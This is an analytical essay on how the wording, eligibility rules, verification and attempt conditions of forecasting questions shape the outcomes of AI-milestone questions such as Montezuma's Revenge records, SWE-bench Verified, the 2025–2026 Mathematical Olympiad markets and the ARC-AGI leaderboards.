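Interest in a test can fade while questions that depend on it are still open. In early 2021, Metaculus users forecast the record score on Montezuma's Revenge for programs without built-in knowledge of the game. Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median forecast of about 81,000 points for January 2022, and Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) had a median of 1.08 million for February 2023. Both questions resolved at 43,791. Forecasters had expected the record to grow about 25-fold, but it didn't change between the two dates. A record can stay the same because programs have reached their limit or because nobody is trying to break it, and the score is identical in either case.

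SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark from the previous section, began to lose its status in February 2026, when OpenAI said it had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Suppose a question was open at the time on whether any developer would report a score above some high threshold by the end of the year. A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a model will be good enough. Before the announcement, she thinks there is a 95% chance that such a model's developer would run the benchmark and publish the score. Afterward, she lowers that chance to 40%. If we ignore false positives and other obstacles, her probability of a Yes drops from 76% to 32%, although she has learned nothing about what models can do.

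A reader who missed the announcement and kept dividing by 0.95 would conclude that the chance of a capable model had dropped to 34%. A No would also be much weaker evidence than before. It would have cut the forecaster's probability of a capable model from 80% to 17% when the benchmark was in regular use, but would cut it only to 71% with most developers ignoring the benchmark.

Forecasts made before a benchmark loses its status therefore remain a useful record of what people expected from the technology, while later ones are mostly about who will bother to publish results. This doesn't apply to questions that accept scores from an independent evaluator, such as Epoch AI, as long as the evaluator keeps running the benchmark. But continued evaluation doesn't fix the benchmark's faults. If some of its tests reject correct solutions, a model may pass the highest thresholds only by remembering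 the particular fixes those tests expect. A Yes resolution at such a threshold could then be worse evidence of programming skill than a No resolution from a period when nobody was attempting the benchmark.

### Famous targets

A famous task will usually be solved before an equally hard but obscure one, because more groups attempt it. Suppose that each serious attempt has a 10% chance of success. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In practice, groups copy each other's methods and tend to fail together, so the advantage of fame is smaller than this calculation suggests.

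Montezuma's Revenge was once such a target. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) called the game a grand challenge for programs that learn by trial and error, and put the best existing algorithm's average score at 11,347. In July of that year, OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) had reported a score of 74,500 from a program that learned from one recorded human game. The record went unchanged in 2022 and 2023, after this burst of effort.

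The 2016 expert survey allows a rough comparison between famous games and an obscure one. Researchers had long used a set of 57 Atari games as a benchmark. The survey's median respondent gave AI an even chance of outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games by 2026, six years later than for Angry Birds. The order turned out to be the reverse. DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in 2020, and Grace, who had run the survey, judged in *Atari early* (2020) that the Atari task had more likely than not become feasible. However, only about 20 experts had answered each version of the Atari question, and Alexander's 2023 grading still listed the task as unmet.

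A forecast can make its target better known. In the forum version of *Atari early*, Grace noted that the Angry Birds contest's website cited her survey as pressure to do better. If contestants had responded by winning, the experts' forecast would have helped cause the result it predicted.

ARC-AGI-3, a more recent benchmark made up of unfamiliar game-like environments, came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it with one version of the software that connects the model to the games, but only 62.7% with the standard version, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

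Fame can also make a Yes less reliable, because discussions of famous tests end up in training data. Epoch AI chose an obscure card game for its *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* so that models would be less likely to know it already. Fame raises both *a* and *f* in the model. When a specialized program reaches a famous target early, people should expect obscure tasks of equal difficulty to take longer. If a general-purpose model reaches it without special preparation, they have less reason to expect a delay.

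### When trying costs almost nothing

In 2019, an attempt at Angry Birds or Dota 2 required a research project. Today, anyone with a subscription can try a general-purpose model on a new task. If enough people do this, *a* should approach 1, and the problem described in this section should mostly disappear.

The argument is largely right for text or code tasks with a clear measure of success. The Portal run would have cost $571 at OpenAI's prices for developers, but OODA Loop reports that the hobbyist's $200 subscription covered it. Even an obscure task can attract repeated attempts. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room game that a blogger wrote in April 2026 as a personal test for new models. The player must find three keys and use them correctly to escape. The blogger kept trying new models until one succeeded in August.

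Even with cheap access to a model, someone has to do the rest of the work. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviewed her prediction that AI would be able to make a good computer game from a one-paragraph prompt. She doubted that any published game met her strict criteria, but thought a model could probably meet them if it had good software for working through a long task. Somebody would still have to set up that software. The Loebner-type test takes place entirely in text, but it needs judges and human participants who will give up several hours.

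Robots are harder for outsiders to test. Clark (2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic's models controlled a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks by itself. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one in under ten minutes. These are the same general-purpose models that handle text, but most Claude subscribers don't own a robot. A forecasting question about robots will therefore often stay unresolved until a company or university publishes a test, even when the software is already on sale.

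Some attempts are still expensive. The two ARC-AGI-3 runs with GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000 and $19,000. People may pay that much to test each leading model on a famous benchmark, though not always right away. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, noted that its competitor Claude Fable 5 still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. An equally expensive but obscure benchmark might never have results for either model.

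Outsiders also can't test a model that its developer hasn't released. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organizations before ordinary subscribers, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. If a question closes before a model's release, only the developer can attempt the task, and forecasters have to guess its plans, much as they did with Dota 2. Traders in the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad markets faced the same problem, and prices fell when no company announced an attempt.

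## Who may compete and whose word counts: the Mathematical Olympiad markets

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. In July 2025, AI systems from two companies reached the gold-medal threshold for the first time. Forecasters had been betting on this for years, but their questions resolved in opposite ways for the same contest and the same systems. The questions differed in which systems could count (*e* in the birdsong model) and who had to confirm the result (*v*).

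### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about the future of AI and looking for a prediction they disagreed on, and they found one about the IMO. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

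Yudkowsky had first given that figure for the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition for AI systems. Its rules require proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and give no partial credit. The developer must also release the system as open source before the first day of the IMO, and others must be able to reproduce its results easily.

When Yudkowsky noticed the open-source rule, he called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could lead to a No even if AI was good enough. He kept his figure but applied it to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". The rule is a distractor because publishing a system determines whether it counts but doesn't change which theorems it can prove.

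That change decided who won the bet. Neither successful company released its system before the 2025 contest, so the answer under the Grand Challenge's rules would have been No.

Christiano had promised Yudkowsky "1 bit" of credit for a Yes. The number comes from comparing the probabilities that the two men gave to the outcome:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky after a Yes, and

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano after a No.

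For an observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally, one bit of evidence would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. Christiano first suggested this interpretation. After a commenter argued that a shift of about 5% would be more reasonable, he moved it to a footnote and conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully enough about the IMO to justify it.

Yudkowsky won even though he had given Yes only a 16% chance. Christiano had encouraged him to state a higher number in advance to earn more credit, but he didn't. Another commenter on the post gave 30%, which would have earned 1.9 bits against Christiano.

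### "Built before the IMO" or "by the end of 2025"

Yudkowsky and Christiano had described slightly different events. Yudkowsky's wording required the capability to exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's required an AI built before an IMO to be able to win gold at it. If a company had finished a system in October 2025, using no data from after June, and the system had then solved five of the July problems, it would have satisfied Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

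About 2,900 people traded on the bet in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market would resolve Yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so Yudkowsky's acknowledgment would have been enough even if Christiano rejected the result. In the comments, traders argued over whether OpenAI's o3 could settle the market early by solving the 2024 problems. One thought it should count if OpenAI confirmed that o3 had never seen them. Another replied that o3 was ineligible because it was built after the 2024 contest. Christiano ruled that he would consider only the 2025 contest.

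He considered a system "built" only if the software had been written, the computers existed, and someone had chosen what to run on them. A company couldn't prepare a hundred systems and report whichever one won gold. If it made its attempt within a week of the contest, he would assume that it hadn't adjusted the system after seeing the problems, unless there was clear evidence otherwise. He would be more suspicious after a longer delay. He would let companies grade their own answers as long as their conclusions looked defensible.

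Christiano preferred his version because it avoided arguments about whether a later system had learned the answers. He estimated that he would have given 10% rather than 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, a small change given how much time traders spent on the ambiguity. The ambiguity ended up making no difference, because both companies announced their results within days of the contest.

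Metaculus dealt with the same problem by requiring a performance equivalent to a gold medal on the most current IMO test, according to the criteria quoted in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. This excludes old contests. But the July 2025 problems remained the most current until July 2026, and their solutions were online for most of that time, so the requirement protects less against memorized answers than Christiano's one-week rule.

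### The scores of July 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. These were the first AI scores to reach the gold threshold, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025). The threshold that year was 35, so either company would have missed gold if its graders had taken off one more point.

IMO coordinators, the mathematicians who mark the students' work, graded Google's solutions. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that they used the same criteria as for students' solutions. OpenAI chose its own graders. Alexander Wei, who led its project, said that three former IMO medalists had marked each proof independently and agreed on every score.

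The official grading may have been less thorough for AI systems than for students. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to evaluate answers on the spot. Students' marks normally come from a confidential marking scheme and discussions among several coordinators, with input from the team leaders. The coordinator also says that no formal rules governed AI participation. But the coordinator doesn't name a company, and IMO president Gregor Dolinar publicly confirmed Google's 35 points.

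Both companies published their proofs, so outsiders could check them without relying on either set of graders. One reader in the same discussion checked Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected both companies to get full marks.

According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar said that the IMO couldn't validate the companies' methods, including whether humans had been involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Luong and Lockhart likewise note that the IMO reviewed only the answers. Official grading gave Google's score more authority than OpenAI's, but people who wanted to know whether an AI had worked alone had to rely on both companies' own accounts.

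### One event, different answers

Manifold hosted several other questions on the 2025 contest. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* accepted any AI system, open or secret, if reliable publications reported its score within a month. Two others restricted which systems could count. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required evidence that people outside the laboratory could run the model and produce the solutions. *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* also accepted a model that its developers had described in detail in a public paper before the contest.

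Kalshi and Polymarket tied their real-money contracts to outside organizations. Polymarket named the Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize), a $10 million fund that XTX Markets launched in November 2023. Its contract would resolve Yes if either source showed that an AI had won "the challenge/prize", according to Struct, a website that displays Polymarket's rules and trades.

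| Market | What a Yes required | Outcome or last known price |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | Yes |
| Manifold, on any AI | Reliable publications report a gold score by August 20, 2025 | 52% before the contest |
| Manifold, on a publicly accessible AI | Outsiders could use the model before the contest | No |
| Manifold, on a published model | Developers released or described the model before the contest | 6% after the July announcements |
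| Kalshi | An AI "has won the gold medal", verified by the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | 30 cents for Yes before the contest |
| Polymarket for 2025, shown on Struct | The Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize shows that an AI has won | 0.1 cents for Yes in the last trades |

The market on the bet rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, according to a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The commenter thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. According to a later comment, the market resolved Yes with Christiano's confirmation.

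Polymarket's contract had attracted about $1 million in trading. Neither of its sources was likely to declare a winner after the July announcements, though these must have looked like a win to buyers who had read only the contract's first sentence, under which a gold medal for any AI meant a Yes. The Grand Challenge had been inactive for years, and its rules excluded both companies' systems anyway. The AIMO Prize was active, but according to XTX Markets, its $5 million grand prize was for the first AI to reach gold standard in an AIMO-approved competition. The winner also had to follow the prize's rules on public sharing.

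The two sources also required different kinds of proof. When XTX Markets announced the prize, Renshaw (2023) pointed out in *AI Math Olympiad Prize* that it would accept problems and proofs in ordinary language, whereas the Grand Challenge used a formal language. Naming both sources therefore gave developers two ways to reach a Yes resolution, but both required them to share their work.

After July 2025, nobody needed a market to estimate whether AI could score gold. P(C) was practically 1, so the equation for the birdsong question reduces to

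P(yes) = *a* × *e* × *v*.

A price of 0.1 cents therefore implied about one chance in a thousand that a successful system would satisfy the contract. A reader who mistook the price for a forecast of AI capability would have thought AI was almost certain to fail at a task it had already done.

Some traders had noticed the difference earlier. In the comments on Manifold, one pointed out that the probability of gold was 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold. Another suggested that the real-money questions were probably about open-source AI. If 70% was the right probability for any AI, then 30% implied that a winning system had a 43% chance of also meeting the stricter terms. Even traders who noticed the stricter terms may have underestimated how hard they were to meet.

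The word "won" in Kalshi's contract was also ambiguous. The IMO gives its medals to students, so the companies could match a gold-medal score but not receive a medal. Reuters nevertheless reported that both companies said their models had won gold medals, while Google's own announcement used the phrase "gold-medal standard". Readers of the contract could reasonably have disagreed about whether a matching score was enough. Metaculus avoided this problem by asking for the "equivalent" of a gold medal.

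The No resolution of the market on public models was more informative. Its creator resolved it on July 29 after the evaluation site MathArena ran public models on the new problems and none came close to gold. One trader objected, citing a new paper that reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that was already public, had solved five of the problems. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints, but promised to pay everyone who had bet on Yes twice their missed winnings if the same prompting method, used with the same models, also won or nearly won gold in 2026.

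The No resolution was correct for readers who wanted to know what the public could do with AI in July 2025, because access was part of their target capability. Most of Polymarket's strict conditions would also have suited someone interested in open-source models, but they were distractors for people who wanted to know whether any AI could reach gold.

### What traders should have learned from silence

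Traders became more pessimistic shortly before the companies announced their scores. One forecaster wrote that the odds of gold had fallen from 50% to about 26% in a week because there was no news of anyone trying. Silence can be good evidence, but how good depends on how likely a successful laboratory would have been to say something by then.

Let *q* be the chance that the public would have heard about an attempt by that date if an AI was going to win gold. Let *r* be the chance that the public would have heard about an attempt if no AI was going to win. By Bayes' rule,

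P(gold | silence) = P(gold)(1 − *q*) / [P(gold)(1 − *q*) + P(no gold)(1 − *r*)].

If *r* is zero and traders start at 50%, silence has the following effect:

| Chance that a winner would already have spoken (*q*) | Probability of gold after silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 41% |
| 0.65 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 5% |

Silence alone justified the fall to 26% only if traders believed that a laboratory on course for gold had a 65% chance of revealing its attempt in advance. The required chance was higher if unsuccessful laboratories sometimes announced their attempts too. If both kinds of laboratory were equally likely to announce, silence would not be evidence either way.

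The companies' earlier behavior didn't support such a high number. In 2024, Google DeepMind published its silver-medal score only after the contest. A trader on Manifold had linked to a retracted article about the result and called it "possibly embargo-breaking", so traders had reason to know that laboratories might be waiting for permission to speak. Companies also have an incentive to keep quiet about an attempt until they know it has succeeded.

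In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both been working on the Olympiad without announcing it. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three at OpenAI took on the project only a few months before the contest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had delayed its announcement at the request of the IMO's board.

Even inside information could have misled forecasters. About two months earlier, OpenAI had declined an IMO invitation to a contest using Lean because its researchers were working in ordinary language. A forecaster who heard only that OpenAI had declined would probably have lowered the odds of gold.

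If *q* was closer to 0.1, the odds should have fallen by three percentage points instead of 24. A trader who believed this could have bought Yes at 26 cents with an expected profit of about 21 cents per share. But traders may have lowered their odds in response to MathArena's poor results for public models as well as the silence. Those results came out at about the same time, though they were only weak evidence about systems that the companies hadn't released.

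The lack of an announcement also mattered because traders were unsure whether anyone would make a serious attempt. One Manifold trader stayed out of the market partly because it was unclear how much the leading laboratories would invest in the IMO. Before the contest, the lack of an announcement can be evidence about *a*, the chance of an attempt, but it is little evidence of how well an unannounced system would do.

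Silence is more informative once a successful company is free to announce its score. If the organizers had lifted all restrictions and weeks had passed without any claim, *q* might have been 0.95, and a forecaster who started at 50% should have lowered that to about 5%. A public entry list would have been similarly informative before the exam, because an empty list after the entry deadline would have shown that no laboratory could produce an official result that year.

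### The 2026 contest

A year later, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems at the contest in Shanghai, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia in the same week. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

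After the students had taken the exam, the companies received the problems and had to submit their answers within a set time. RedNote said that it allowed no human intervention and that the IMO's organizers graded the answers.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, ran the problems on four more AI models, including one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that all four scored 42. When GMA News published its article, however, only Huawei and RedNote had announced their own scores. A forecaster who took the other laboratories' silence as a sign of weakness would have been wrong about at least two of them. Das's test also showed how much *a* had changed. In 2025, only their developers could use the gold-medal systems, but a year later an investor could test several systems that were at least as good.

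Polymarket opened a new contract for 2026 with the same two sources. Struct shows Yes trading at 82 cents before the contest, compared with 0.1 cents in the last trades of the 2025 version. AI was already good enough for gold in 2025, so its improvement since then can't explain the difference. Traders must have thought that one of the two sources was much more likely to recognize a winner, or that Polymarket would accept a looser reading of its rules.

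The price deserves little weight because people had traded only about $6,000 in total, and one account took the other side of most of the latest trades. RedNote's perfect score didn't settle the contract by itself. Chen reports that the company planned to open-source its model "in the near future". That was too late for the Grand Challenge, which requires release before the contest begins. XTX Markets asks participants to comply with its sharing rules by the time it awards the prize, so a later release could still qualify, but only if the AIMO Prize had approved the competition.

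### How much of the forecasters' error came from wording

Forecasters with no money in these markets also expected AI to fail. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to the IMO result that AI achieved in July 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%.

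The institute counted a gold-level performance as success, but its chart describes the event as AI winning "a gold medal". Some forecasters may have doubted that the IMO would recognize a machine, or that a company would enter one. The percentages don't distinguish these doubts from doubts about the technology, but they do limit how much the wording could explain.

If the superforecasters had thought there was a 50% chance that AI would be good enough, they could only have arrived at 2.3% by giving a capable system less than a 5% chance of attempting the contest and having its result accepted. That would have been extremely low for a famous contest that companies were eager to win.

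The tournament's other AI questions, about scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, provide a better comparison because they didn't depend on medals or on whether a contest admitted machines. Superforecasters assigned an average probability of 12% to the results that AI achieved on these benchmarks, and experts assigned 30%.

Few people in 2022 would have thought IMO gold easier to achieve than those results. If the superforecasters gave the capability at most a 12% chance, the wording and other obstacles could have reduced their forecast by a factor of at most about five. For experts, the factor is at most 3.5.

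The same "bits" that Christiano used can divide up the error. A forecaster who gives probability *p* to something that happens is surprised by −log₂ *p* bits:

| Group | Total surprise | Most that wording could explain | Least due to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5.4 bits | 2.4 bits | 3.0 bits |
| Experts | 3.5 bits | 1.8 bits | 1.7 bits |

On this generous estimate, wording explains less than half of the superforecasters' error and about half of the experts'. The true share is probably much smaller, because the estimate assumes that forecasters thought winning IMO gold would be no harder than reaching the benchmark scores, even though the IMO requires complete proofs and MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

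Christiano's forecast also suggests that wording had only a small effect. He gave 8% to a version of the question with no open-source rule and no requirement for an official medal, which was almost the same as the forecast from the tournament's experts. Extending the deadline to the end of 2025 would have raised his figure only to 10%.

In a note on Manifold before the contest, Christiano attributed part of his error to overestimating how hard the problems were for machines. But he thought the main reason was unexpectedly fast progress, which he placed near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He had thought AI was most likely to win gold with a specialized theorem prover in a year when the problems happened to suit it. He believed such years made up 10–20% of contests. He also thought a language model was very unlikely to solve the hardest combinatorics problems, which call for unusual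 ideas rather than standard methods.

Google's 2025 system was instead a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary English. Christiano had misjudged which kind of system would succeed, and no change to the resolution criteria would have fixed that. By his own account, a win would also be important evidence about AI, beyond settling a bet. In 2022 he had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

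### Why strict rules can be worth their cost

The open-source rule that Yudkowsky disliked would have settled the questions that Dolinar couldn't answer. If a company releases its system before the contest, anyone can run it on the new problems and see whether it produces similar proofs. The company can't train the released version on the solutions or quietly replace it with a better one. Christiano needed several paragraphs to define "built before the IMO", and he still had to give companies the benefit of the doubt. Requiring an early public release would have made most of that definition unnecessary.

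The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how openness helps. The researchers used a public model and described their method, so traders could examine it within days. Readers found that the prompts for the first two problems suggested a general approach, such as induction. Traders could then decide whether these hints disqualified the result. Google and OpenAI published their proofs but not their exact prompts, so nobody outside the companies could check for similar hints.

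Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the result depend less on who judges them. Under the IMO Grand Challenge rules, software must be able to verify each proof within ten minutes. Both companies scored exactly 35 in 2025, so a single disagreement between human graders could have changed the result. Lean proofs would have left much less room for disagreement, although someone would still have had to check that each formal statement matched the original problem.

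Official entry solves a different problem, selective reporting. The IMO publishes students' marks even when they score zero, as the coordinator observed, but a company that tests its system privately can keep a bad score secret. If twenty companies try and only the one that succeeds announces its result, the public sees a 100% success rate. Compulsory registration before the exam would reveal the failures and let forecasters know how many serious attempts to expect.

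These benefits are largest for people who need a result they can trust, such as a charity awarding $5 million. A strict rule reduces *f*, the chance of a false positive, but it also reduces *e* and *v*. In 2025, a market with such a rule would have resolved No despite two correct sets of proofs. For a forecaster who wanted to know whether any AI could reach gold, the lower *f* was not worth the reduction in *e* and *v*, because anyone with enough mathematical training could read the proofs.

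Companies rarely want to give away their best system before a contest, but some will release it later, as RedNote planned to do. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of its model before the exam and release the model afterward. Outsiders could then confirm that the two matched, and the company would keep its advantage during the exam.

A question writer can also ask separately whether any AI will win gold and whether an open-source AI will. Suppose the first question trades at 50 cents and the second at 10 cents. An open-source winner would satisfy both, so the prices imply a one-in-five chance that, if any AI wins gold, an open-source one will too. If traders had seen both prices in 2025, they would have known how much of Polymarket's low price was due to the open-source requirement and how much to doubts that an AI could do the mathematics.

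## Time, computing power and help: the conditions of an attempt

A company can get different scores from the same model in the same contest by giving it more time or more help. Terence Tao, a mathematician and IMO gold medalist, made this argument on Mastodon in July 2025, on the day OpenAI announced the first gold-medal score. He said that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets and with how people report the results, though it is tempting to treat capability as a single quantity that puts a task either within reach of current tools or beyond it.

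Tao illustrated this with the human contest. Each country sends six students and a team leader, who takes no part in the exam. The students work alone with pen and paper and get four and a half hours a day for three problems. Tao then imagined changes to this format, with the students still producing the solutions in every version.

| Change to the contest | Effect on the reported success rate |
|---|---|
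| Students get several days for each problem | Rises for problems that give way to a long search, but not for those that need an idea the students would never have |
| The leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient form | Rises if students would have lost time setting the problem up |
| Students can use algebra software, proof checkers, textbooks and the internet | Rises most for long calculations and for problems with published solutions |
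| The six students work on each problem together | Rises because they share partial results and avoid each other's dead ends |
| The leader suggests approaches and steps in when a student is stuck | Rises by an amount that depends on the leader's skill |
| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Rises sharply if students succeed occasionally and the leader can recognize a good proof |
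| The leader withdraws the team without telling anyone if no solution is good enough | Rises because the failures disappear from the record |

Some of these effects are larger than they look. If each student has a 20% chance of solving a problem, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the six succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If the leader picked a solution at random, the chance of submitting a correct one would still be 20%, so the gain depends on the leader's ability to recognize a good solution. Scientific American notes that AI models often use the same strategy, called "best-of-n", writing several solutions and grading them to choose the strongest.

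Extra time can matter even more. Suppose a student has a 5% chance of finding the solution in any given hour. An hour and a half, the average time per problem at the IMO, gives a 7% chance of success, while three days without a break give about 98%. A limit in hours is also easier to get around for AI systems, because a company can fit far more work into the same four and a half hours by using more computers. Tao compared this to a team leader putting students in a machine where months pass during the exam. In 2025, the IMO couldn't validate how much computing power was used.

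Tao concluded that students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold under some of the other conditions. He said he wouldn't comment on self-reported results unless the developer had disclosed its method before the contest. *IMO 2025* (2025), an account by someone who attended, proposes having an arbiter from outside the companies set the conditions publicly.

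Tao had raised similar points about a weaker AI result a year earlier, which counts against a commenter's claim on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that his argument was a sign of denial. A better objection is that the changes he describes mainly help people who are already good at Olympiad problems. An average student with a week per problem and an attentive leader would still solve almost nothing. The conditions can therefore leave it unclear whether a system deserves bronze or gold, but they don't account for its ability to write several correct Olympiad proofs.

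### DeepMind's silver-medal score in 2024

The weaker result came from two specialized Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO and earned 28 points, a silver-medal score. People first translated the problems into a formal language that the systems could process. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

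Three of Tao's changes apply here: extra time, rewritten problems and a proof checker. In 2024 Tao called the result "great work" but pointed out that it had taken a lot of computing power per problem and human help with the translation. He added that it wasn't directly comparable with NuminaMath, an open-source model that had just won a progress prize from the AIMO Prize. NuminaMath needed no human help and used orders of magnitude less computing power, but it solved easier problems with numerical answers.

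A forecasting question on whether AI would earn a silver-medal score in 2024 could therefore have resolved either way. Requiring the AI to work "under the same conditions as the students" would have made the answer No.

Epoch AI didn't consider the three days particularly relevant. It argued that the most interesting question was whether a system could solve the problems at all, because engineers can usually speed it up afterward. A year later, Google's new system worked within the students' time limit and from the official text of the problems. But it was a language model, a different kind of system, so its speed doesn't show that engineers could have made AlphaProof fast enough.

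The 2025 attempt also had help. According to Luong and Lockhart, Google's model explored several possible solutions in parallel, which resembles Tao's students working as a team. Google also gave it some general tips on approaching IMO problems and a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, which students can study beforehand but can't take into the exam.

### Which conditions belong to the capability

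An entry deadline is clearly a distractor, but the conditions of an attempt are harder to classify. Solving a problem in three days may or may not be the same ability as solving it in an afternoon. A condition belongs to the target capability if the person using the forecast would make a different decision if an AI did the task but broke that condition. Otherwise, it is a distractor.

Whether a time limit is part of the capability or a distractor depends on how long the user can wait. The birdsong charity records birds in spring and needs the results by autumn, so a program that takes an hour to identify each song would be good enough. A contest limit of ten seconds per song would be a distractor for the charity, but part of the capability for an airport that wants a warning of birds near the runway.

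An internet ban stops a program from looking up answers, but it also excludes any model that runs on its developer's servers. The charity should want to prevent lookups if the contest's recordings are online with the species named, because a program that found them there might fail on new recordings. It should care whether a model can run offline only if its volunteers work somewhere without a connection. The contest could satisfy the charity by using unpublished recordings and allowing internet access.

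A training cutoff requires the developer to have finished training the model before the test became public. Users don't care about the date itself, but without the cutoff the charity would trust a win less, because the program might have memorized the answers. The cutoff lowers *f*, the chance of a Yes without the capability, but it also excludes newer models that never saw the test. Newly written problems give the same protection.

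Whether the resolution criteria should include a cost ceiling depends on the budget of whoever would use the AI. A program that costs $1 million per survey is useless to the charity, so its question should include a ceiling. A government worried that AI could help a hostile state build weapons should leave the ceiling out, because the hostile state could pay.

Different readers of a public question may need different conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, addresses this by keeping separate records for each set of conditions.

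### The ARC Prize and its leaderboard

ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which a system has to work out a rule and apply it to a new grid. A system gets two guesses for each grid, and a guess counts only if it matches the answer exactly. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. People can compete for money on both, under rules that ARC Prize set for 2026:

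- Entrants must release their own code and methods under a permissive license before they receive official scores on the hidden test. Any components by other people must be open source too.
- Entries run without internet access on the competition site Kaggle. This excludes GPT, Claude and other models that people can use only through a company's servers.
- Each entry has to work within a limited amount of computing power.

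ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the computing limit at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry limited to twelve hours on four modest graphics processors for ARC-AGI-2, and nine hours on a single processor for ARC-AGI-3. To fit an open model with 176 billion parameters within these limits, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at very low precision. The compressed model still scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 competition leaderboard.

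The foundation tests commercial models through their developers' online services and lists them on a separate "verified" leaderboard, which has two scores for ARC-AGI-3. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal software and can keep only the notes it writes for itself. The "provider adapter" also uses the developer's own features for preserving a model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results of both the competition and the commercial tests as of December 4, 2026.

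| | Prize competition | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% (Yi-Chia Chen) | Effectively saturated by March 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Not applicable | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | Not applicable | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, prize conditions | 72.56% (Tufa Labs) | Not eligible |

The March entry comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Prize submissions were much further from the target at that point. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best submission in the previous competition scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle.

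A bettor on Manifold confused the two records in 2025. The bettor reasoned that AI usually masters a benchmark soon after it starts to make progress, and bought shares in a market on ARC-AGI-2. When xAI's commercial model Grok 4 set a record score, the price didn't move, which made the bettor suspicious enough to read the rules. The market counted only entries eligible for the prize, which excluded Grok 4 and any commercial model that beat it, so the bettor sold. Scores from 2026 confirm that the bettor's reasoning about AI was sound, but the market used a different leaderboard.

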